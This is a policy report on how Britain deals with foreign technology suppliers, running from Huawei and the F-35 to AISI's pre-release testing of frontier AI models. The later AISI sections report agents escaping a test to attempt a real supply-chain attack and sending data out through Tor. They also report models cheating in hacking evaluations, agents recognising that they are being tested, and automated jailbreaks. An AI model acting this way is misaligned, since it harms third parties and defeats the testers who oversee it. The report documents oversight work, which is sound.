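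On 26 May 2006, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the F-35 fighter and would have "operational sovereignty" over it. Warwick noted at the time that their governments were still working out the details. Lord Drayson, Britain's defence procurement minister, signed the agreement for the next stage of the programme on 12 December, saying he had received "the necessary assurances" (FlightGlobal). The detailed assurances are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the aircraft's code British engineers have seen.

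In November 2009 the Pentagon announced it would not release the source code to any partner. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving it. The next year, the Commons defence committee still saw unresolved issues.

Britain can fly its F-35s where it likes without American permission for each mission. But the files the aircraft uses to recognise threats come from a laboratory at an American air base in Florida, where British staff work alongside those of other partners. Spare parts come from a shared pool that the Pentagon manages. Britain also has to wait its turn for the software work needed to fire its weapons from the aircraft. In 2025 the British government expected two British-backed missiles, Meteor and Spear 3, to be ready on the F-35 only in the early 2030s. British forces would go years without the upgrade Britain was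 promised in 2006, although the United States had not refused it.

### Why Turkey lost its aircraft

Turkey was a partner in the F-35 programme too, though in a lower tier. It planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its factories made more than 900 of the jet's parts. In July 2019 it began receiving the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. Within a week of the first delivery, the White House announced that Turkey was out of the programme.

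By then Turkey had formally received four F-35s, but they never left the United States, where Turkish pilots were training on them. The US Air Force later bought the Turkish aircraft. Turkish factories kept some of their orders for about three more years because the Pentagon needed time to find other suppliers. Turkey's place in the supply chain thus gave its companies some protection but did not get the country any aircraft.

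Britain is a closer ally than Turkey and has done nothing comparable to buying the S-400. Still, Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme shows that the United States can remove a partner despite its investment. It also shows how much access depends on the supplier's confidence that its secrets will not leak. Likewise, the Banbury centre's second building had to satisfy both Huawei's and the British government's security teams before it could hold the company's code.

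### What the suppliers wanted in return

Huawei accepted inspection because it wanted British customers. It probably also expected Britain's approval to help it sell elsewhere, since Guo quoted a British official who called the regime "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" that Huawei faced anywhere. Huawei's investment in Britain, including a 2013 commitment to spend £1.3 billion, gave ministers a reason to make the arrangement work.

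In the F-35 dispute, Britain was the investor, and its money and orders helped spread the programme's costs. Its departure could have encouraged other partners to leave. Drayson's threat was useful because he made it before signing, when the Americans still wanted something from him. A country has much less leverage once it has built its forces around an aircraft.

### The four questions

The inspection of Huawei depended on written arrangements between the company and the government, which bound Huawei fairly well but had weak points. In December 2020 Huawei was late in renewing the letter that let the director control the centre's budget and hiring. A contractual problem that year also limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. No arrangement with Huawei could bind the United States. The F-35 promise did come from a US president, but its wording was loose enough for the Pentagon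 to withhold the source code without clearly breaking the promise.

Installed Huawei equipment keeps working if the company stops supporting it, but becomes less safe as new flaws go unrepaired. The American chip rules took effect over months, and Britain gave itself seven years to adapt. The Pentagon denies that the F-35 has a kill switch. If the Pentagon stopped supplying parts and software, British aircraft could still fly at first, but fewer would be fit for combat over time.

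Britain could replace Huawei with Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland, though Dowden complained that the country had become "dangerously reliant on too few vendors" (The Canary). Britain's alternative to the F-35 became much worse after 2006. Its aircraft carriers were designed without catapults, so they needed the version of the F-35 that can take off from a short deck and land vertically. By 2012 the estimated cost of converting one carrier for other aircraft had reached about £2 billion, and the government abandoned the conversion.

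Inspecting Huawei cost the government little, and the company kept cooperating and paying even after the worst reports. Acting against it was expensive because operators had to replace equipment they had already bought. The decision to act against Huawei became legally binding on operators only in October 2022, under a 2021 law whose powers ministers now want to adapt for other critical sectors (Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Britain seems to have lost nothing from Drayson's threat, but he never had to carry it out.

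### A laboratory that needs the supplier's permission

The Banbury centre is the closest precedent for the AI Security Institute (AISI), because in both, British experts look for dangers in a foreign company's product and need that company's help. AISI is more independent in one respect, since the government employs its staff and pays for its work. But Darroch kept the Banbury engineers on Huawei's payroll because he thought outsiders would see less. AISI's testers are outsiders, and they rely on access that developers grant voluntarily.

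AISI also has to establish that the model it tested is the one the public gets. A developer may train a model further after testing, or change its safeguards. Testers with both sets of weights could easily check that they match by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if even one number in a file does. Testers who reach a model only through the developer's servers cannot do this themselves. Even if the weights matched, the public version could behave differently, because the instructions and filters around a model also affect what it does.

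AISI would still learn less from full access to a model's weights than the Banbury engineers learned from source code. Programmers can spot unsafe code by reading it, but nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights. AISI therefore has to learn mostly by running the model, which makes long and early access especially valuable.

Huawei needed British approval to keep selling to British operators, who could buy from its rivals instead, whereas American AI developers can sell their models in Britain without AISI's approval. The US government had to act against Huawei indirectly, through the factories that made its chips, but it can give orders directly to an American AI developer, so it could end British testing much faster.

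## What happens when a smaller market regulates American technology firms?

The US government can give orders to American AI developers, but Britain can also regulate those that want British customers. A company may comply or stop offering the product in Britain. The US government may also retaliate with trade measures.

Since the start of 2025, the social network X has complied at least in part with British regulation by sending the communications regulator Ofcom its first quarterly report on suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). In the same period, Apple withdrew an encryption feature from Britain, and the US government suspended a technology agreement with Britain during an argument over trade barriers.

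### Apple and the secret order

Apple's iCloud stores copies of customers' photos, files and phone backups. Apple normally holds the keys to the backups, so it can decrypt them if it receives a valid warrant. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys on the customer's devices instead, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to.

In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Washington Post revealed it on 7 February. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to carry out later warrants, which can include removing its own encryption, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company cannot disclose the notice without permission, but it can ask for a review and then appeal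 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on 21 February 2025 and challenged the order. Martin (2026) judges in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the withdrawal amounted to compliance. This is largely right within Britain, because Apple can still decrypt the backups of customers who never turned the setting on. But according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a court filing showed that the original order would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

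This brought in the American government. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, which covered the effect on the CLOUD Act agreement that British investigators use to get data from American companies. Trump compared the British demand to something one would hear about in China. In July the Financial Times quoted a British official who said the dispute was annoying the vice-president and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down".

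On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September, and that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to rescind it. The new order covered only British users, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*.

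The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. It had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general, but not discuss the details with Congress, according to a letter from two of its members quoted in the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

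On 19 November 2026 those three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed such an order against the government's wishes. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027, partly in private. British customers who had not turned the setting on before Apple withdrew it still cannot use it.

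American pressure seems to have protected Americans without restoring the feature for Britons. If the US government took the same approach to AI, it might tolerate a British rule that affected only the version of a model sold in Britain, but oppose one that changed the model everywhere. This would seriously limit British safety policy, because a model used abroad can still harm people in Britain.

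### Grok and the slow pace of enforcement

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children from other harmful material. It applies to foreign services with enough links to Britain. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to stop dealing with a service.

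On 12 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after reports that people had used Grok, the chatbot built into the network, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, including assessing risks and dealing with illegal content. X introduced measures to limit the spread of manipulated images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Britain's data protection regulator and foreign regulators had also opened investigations, so X's measures can't be credited to Ofcom alone.

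The case was still open on 14 October, nine months later. The law requires Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and let the company respond before making a final decision. These steps protect companies from arbitrary penalties, but a developer could release and replace a model before Ofcom finished investigating it.

A regulator with power over a website does not necessarily have power over the model behind it. The Act covered X because users share content there, but it did not cover images made with the separate Grok service, so Ofcom could not investigate that service for generating illegal images. Parliament had written the law mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites.

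Cooperation between a regulator and a platform can bring improvements. X's quarterly report on hate and terror content showed that the company was reviewing user complaints faster, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, though Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X was removing illegal material.

A company with no staff or assets in Britain can ignore the regulator, Ofcom. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

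Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, acknowledged in a letter to a House of Lords committee that fines are difficult to collect from overseas sites without British assets. Ofcom also can't seek a blocking order against a site that has stopped breaking the rules by shutting out British users, even if the site could easily let them back in. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider a power to require urgent temporary action, because the courts are not especially fast. The large AI developers would find a fine harder to ignore than 4chan would, because they have offices and paying customers in Britain.

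### The digital services tax

Since April 2020 Britain has charged a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised about £800 million in a recent year. Only 18 companies paid it in its first year, and five of them paid around 90% of the total, according to City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax*. Most of the money comes from American companies, so the US government calls the tax discriminatory, while British ministers call it a proportionate tax on business done in Britain.

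In February 2025 Trump ordered his trade representative to consider reviving investigations that could lead to tariffs on Britain and other countries with digital services taxes. Britain kept its tax under the limited trade deal that it and the United States announced that May. According to investingLive (2026), Downing Street presented this as a success, but Starmer would not guarantee that the tax would stay out of future negotiations.

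The same deal gave Britain tariff concessions that the United States could withdraw. In December 2025 the British government told Parliament that British exporters had a special 10% tariff on cars and that Britain was the only country with a preferential 25% rate on steel and aluminium (UK Parliament's *UK-US Trade* (2025)).

Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" in April 2026, and in June he threatened 100% tariffs on any country with a digital services tax. The Spectator Australia's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, insisted in August that the threat was "not a bluff". *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that Burnham's government then indicated it might reconsider the tax. On 21 September campaigners were still urging ministers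 to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

The threat works because it is much larger than the tax. Britain sells the United States goods worth tens of billions of pounds a year, and a 100% tariff would hurt industries unrelated to the tax, such as carmaking and distilling. Ministers would then have to defend an £800 million tax to people losing their jobs over it. Canada faced a similar choice in June 2025, when Trump broke off trade talks over its digital tax. Two days later, Canada said it would scrap the tax.

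A British rule on AI testing would raise little or no money, so ministers might find it even harder to defend than the digital tax if the United States threatened tariffs. It might also provoke a weaker reaction, since testing costs a developer much less than a tax on its revenue. The digital tax therefore shows how the United States might retaliate, but it is a poor guide to how likely that is.

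### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It included cooperation between AISI and CAISI. Ministers promoted it alongside £31 billion of investment that American companies had pledged separately.

The United States suspended the deal in December, a few weeks after the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, kept the digital services tax in her Budget. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* links the two events, but also reports American frustration over Britain's refusal to give way on trade barriers other than tariffs, so the tax was probably one grievance among several. Under its text, the deal would operate only if the wider trade agreement progressed, so Washington could suspend it without breaking a promise.

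The Treasury was still negotiating a wider economic deal with Washington in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). It is unclear whether the technology deal has resumed. Even if AISI and CAISI kept working together, the suspension set a bad precedent for Britain, because it made their cooperation part of a package that American negotiators could withhold over a tax or a food standard.

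### Does a larger market do better?

The European Union has about 450 million people, and it has long used access to its consumers to impose strict rules on foreign technology companies. Its AI Act also gives it legal powers that Britain lacks over general-purpose models.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over the technical documents the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to check its compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's online interface or other technical means.

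The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to comply. It can also order a developer to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market, which would give the Commission a veto, but only over sales in Europe.

These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It seems that no fine or compulsory evaluation under them has been publicly announced since, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has obtained access to the newest models. In June RUSI observed that developers were reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. They may worry that anything they show its testers could become evidence against them. AISI can't fine anyone, so developers may be more willing to share things with it.

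The EU has been firmer than Britain in some disputes. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that the June tariff threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, and that the EU did not back down. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's online safety law. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of censoring Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law, and two others ran British organisations.

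Despite its size, Europe has also faced pressure at home. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws and delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, which were due to apply in August 2026. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) attributes the proposal to concerns about implementation and Europe's competitiveness. The separate rules for general-purpose models, including Articles 91 and 92, stayed on schedule.

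### Do companies hold back their models?

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

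| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model at the time | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The percentages count a minor model as much as a company's best one. The last row is more reassuring for Britain, which never waited longer than the United States for the top model on a widely used capability index. Even in the EU, developers could use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API from the day it launched in the United States.

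The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The most common regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially where a company had trained a model on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video seemed to face more trouble than text-only models.

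Regulation therefore probably helped cause most of the delays, but the study does not prove this for each one. Companies' public explanations are weak evidence because they may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that a product isn't ready.

Britain and the EU have very similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. The launch of Google's chatbot Bard fits this explanation. Google released Bard in Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. CEPA, a think tank, recounts that Google postponed the EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns.

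The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. Euronews (2026) reports that companies increasingly cite the Act, along with data protection and competition rules, to explain late European launches. They may yet be right about the Act. Its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026, so the study can't show how developers respond to compulsory evaluation.

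That gap matters in Britain, where Smith (2026) used the 7% figure in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* to argue against a proposed testing law. The figure shows that rules can delay models, but it mostly reflects rules about personal data. A safety test might cause shorter or longer delays, depending on how long it took and whether a company could release the model during the test.

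Delays had become less common over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. But some models went only to selected organisations. After the American order of June 2026, the researchers suggested that US national security policy might now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

### The four questions

Apple and X have both taken Britain's statutory powers over them seriously. Apple changed its product and went to a tribunal, and X sent in its reports. None of these laws binds the US government, and the Tech Prosperity Deal bound it very little. The EU has the strongest written right of access to AI models, but it is not yet known how developers will respond when the AI Office insists on using it.

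Apple could withdraw its encryption setting overnight by changing its software, and an AI developer could withhold a model just as quickly. Britain's regulators are much slower because they have to investigate and hear the company's side, and they often need a court order to block a service. Tariffs usually take weeks or months to take effect, which leaves time to negotiate, but the threat alone can change a government's position.

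Apple could easily remove one feature and keep selling phones in Britain. An AI company could similarly withhold its newest model and offer an older one. It would lose some British sales, but far fewer than if it left the country. The risk of losing British customers to rivals gives the company a reason to stay, unless the same rule applies to those rivals.

Britain narrowed its first order to Apple because of the American reaction, and British customers lost a security feature. The digital tax has put Britain's tariff preferences at risk and may have contributed to the suspension of the technology deal. Data protection rules have probably delayed some AI models. By October 2026, the United States had not imposed a comparable penalty on Britain over Ofcom's investigation of X, but Ofcom had not yet decided whether to fine the company.

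## How do Britain's pre-deployment evaluations work, and what have they changed?

AISI tests frontier models before release only if their developers agree, because it cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release. It also has no power comparable to Ofcom's to fine companies that break the rules.

### A research body in a government department

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. According to AISI, by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that they include former employees of OpenAI and Google.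 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts this recruitment as a success because the government pays less than the industry.

After the government's 2026 reorganisation, AISI still describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also has a link to the centre of government through Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

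The government signed voluntary memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. AISI expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it added an agreement with Microsoft that covers tests for dangerous abilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

The main foreign partner of Britain's AI Security Institute is the American institute now called CAISI. In April 2024 the two agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. That year they published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Their cooperation continued after the suspension of the Tech Prosperity Deal in December 2025. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it was worse at hacking than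 the leading American closed models.

### From arrival to publication

An evaluation starts when a developer gives AISI access to a version of the model close to the one it plans to release. AISI may have little time to test it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched it about a week later.

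The developer also decides how deeply the testers can look. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the think tank RUSI, describe three levels:

- With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer does.
- Grey-box access adds part of the model's inner workings, such as the raw text of its reasoning, or lets the tester train it further on new examples.
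- White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

A tester at any of these levels may also need the safeguards removed. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, and when a request is blocked, the tester can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. AISI can have the filters switched off because developers treat it as a "trusted testing partner". It seems to test closed models mostly through the developer's own service, with some safeguards off, rather than on a copy of the weights.

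The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself to other machines. In late 2023, the best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time. Two years later the figure was above 40%, according to AISI's first review of trends. AISI also examines whether a model would misbehave without being asked, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

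Staff test safeguards separately, by acting as attackers. In May 2026 a journalist watched four of them try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm.

AISI gives its findings to the British government and to the developer, which can then fix weaknesses before release. It publishes some of them, often after the launch. Under a policy set out in February 2024, it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot train models to pass its tests, and it does not publish commercially sensitive or security-related results. Both rules are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from knowing whether the published results are the most worrying ones. AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, and its public reports cover only some of that work.

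### The risks of letting testers in

A developer takes a risk when it gives outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues drew up a matrix that rates how much each type of access would help someone steal, alter or misuse a closed model. Google funded the study, which covers private evaluators and leaves out government regulators, but much of it applies to AISI too. These are four of the seven types of access and four of the risks:

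| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal workings | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or safeguards | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

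The ratings are rough judgements based on published research, known incidents and discussions with experts. The first row is rated "high", but a tester who asks a released model questions adds little risk, because customers can do the same. Sharing the weights adds more risk, because a thief who copies them can keep the model for good. This helps explain why a developer might switch off its filters for AISI but refuse to hand over the weights.

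Some of the recommended protections would make testing less independent. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the questions. This would help catch a thief but would also show the developer what the testers are looking for. If those questions ended up in the next model's training data, its score could improve without the model becoming safer.

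The study also concentrates on human mistakes and attacks and mostly leaves aside misbehaviour by the model itself, which was the problem AISI had in July 2026. AISI was running a hacking test with the filters off and access to the open internet, to match the conditions of a real attacker. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities.

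AISI found that AI agents, models that can run programs and act over many steps, had taken action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The software's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, according to DataCentreNews UK. Setup errors in some runs may have made the task harder, but some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had a legitimate way to finish it.

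AISI published an account of the incident and announced tighter security in October. Developers may still be more reluctant to lend the institute a model with the safeguards off.

### Claude Mythos and a weakly defended network

AISI builds cyber ranges for its hacking tests. These are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defences. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

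Early models completed few steps. AISI sets an agent's working limit in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 450*, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. The jump from about ten steps to all 32 came partly from longer runs, because no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI had also planted weaknesses in the network for the models to find, so the result showed that Mythos could attack a badly protected company, but not how it would do against a better protected one.

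### GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations

In September 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour as well as its skill. It placed the model in simulations and recorded whether it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI had seen the same kind of misconduct in July, but this time it happened in a setting where it could not hurt anyone.

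The comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra behaves worse than Anthropic's. It is also hard to know how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet. A model may act more recklessly if it detects that its surroundings are simulated, or more carefully if it infers that it may be in a test. Agents can be good at working this out. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an agent in a sealed environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Still, the July incident makes it hard to dismiss such attacks as limited to simulations.

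### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC, the agency that dealt with Huawei, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
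|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides using existing tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute with Nate Burnikell, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

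The result has three large qualifications. AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had no security team to notice the intruder and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the newer models seem to be a big advance.

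Zero Energy has already lost much of its value as a test. Once a model succeeds in every run, the range can show whether its successor is faster or cheaper, but not what else the successor can do. AISI will have to keep building harder networks to stay useful, and each one takes months of expert work.

### Why good tests need more compute

AISI's scores can be too high or too low. They may be too high if a model cheats and the testers don't read the records of each run closely enough to notice. AISI found that models tried to cheat in all of its hacking evaluations, though nobody had prompted them to. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*.

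Scores may also be too low because tests stop early. Evaluators limit the number of tokens a model can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI explains that this used to do little harm because older models got stuck and extra tokens rarely helped. Newer models make good use of extra tokens.

AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with different token budgets. It estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete at least 80% of the time. For the best models, the limit was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in measured progress over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

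Longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a government could conclude that a model was safe only because the test ended too soon. On a set of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token limit, probably because more time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

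MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the briefing's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". So far the costs are modest. At the median price, a dozen Zero Energy runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, far less than five months of skilled work on the network. But tests that use billions of tokens and are repeated many times for each new model could cost much more, even as token prices fall.

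### Who hosts the tests and who pays

AISI runs its test-management software on its own research platform, but testing a closed model normally requires the developer's servers too. AISI therefore depends on the company for both permission and computing power.

In its first two years AISI used developers' services and a small cluster of its own, according to AI Tech Connect, a minor website. It then moved its research to Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, over the nine months or so to March 2026. Isambard-AI can run a closed model only if the developer supplies a copy, so it doesn't solve the problem of access to weights and unreleased models, although the site claims it does.

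Isambard-AI does let AISI test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. These tests are useful because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. But the government can't learn about the risks of a more capable closed model by testing an open-weight one.

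British taxpayers fund AISI's staff and Isambard-AI. It is unclear who pays when AISI uses a closed model, since the costs it published for Zero Energy are estimates and may not match any bill. If developers provide the usage free, AISI saves money but needs their agreement to increase the token budget. A company could then weaken a test without refusing it, by offering too few tokens.

### What the tests have changed

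The best evidence that the evaluations have had an effect concerns safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but their source is the annual report of the department that runs AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed part of this. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic said that one discovery had led it to redesign its safeguards.

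Both sides benefit from presenting the partnership as a success, and there is no public list of how many fixes were made or which ones came before release. But a company has little reason to invent stories of outsiders defeating its defences, so at least some of the fixes were probably real. The fixes have not made safeguards dependable. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and it worked against the best-defended systems. The Huawei inspectors saw something similar when the company fixed particular faults without improving its general standards.

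There is no clear public example of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking skills, but it had its own test results and might have done the same without AISI. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability, the top level on its scale, and AISI said its own results supported that rating. The launch therefore relied on safeguards that AISI had switched off for the Zero Energy test.

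No developer seems to have publicly disputed a finding either. AISI's work may be sound, but a high hacking score also makes a model look capable, so its developer has little reason to contest it. A finding of bad behaviour, such as the one about GPT-6 Astra, is much less flattering, so the response to it would better show how developers take criticism.

Some of AISI's influence is easier to confirm from outside. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

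Ministers also listen to AISI. At the end of November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than human control, and he wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). So far AISI may have had more effect on what the British government says about AI than on when companies release it.

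### Does reliance on goodwill weaken the tester?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer count on early access to models. That access depends on companies' goodwill, and in the autumn of 2026 AISI lost access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back. They want AISI to do more work that doesn't require early access, such as setting requirements for British testing firms and studying how to trace what AI agents do. This would keep the institute useful if companies denied it access, though ministers would not learn much from it about the next closed model.

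Dependence on the companies it tests could also make AISI less frank. Those companies are becoming partners in other British projects. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If AISI feared losing access, it might soften a bad result or leave it unpublished.

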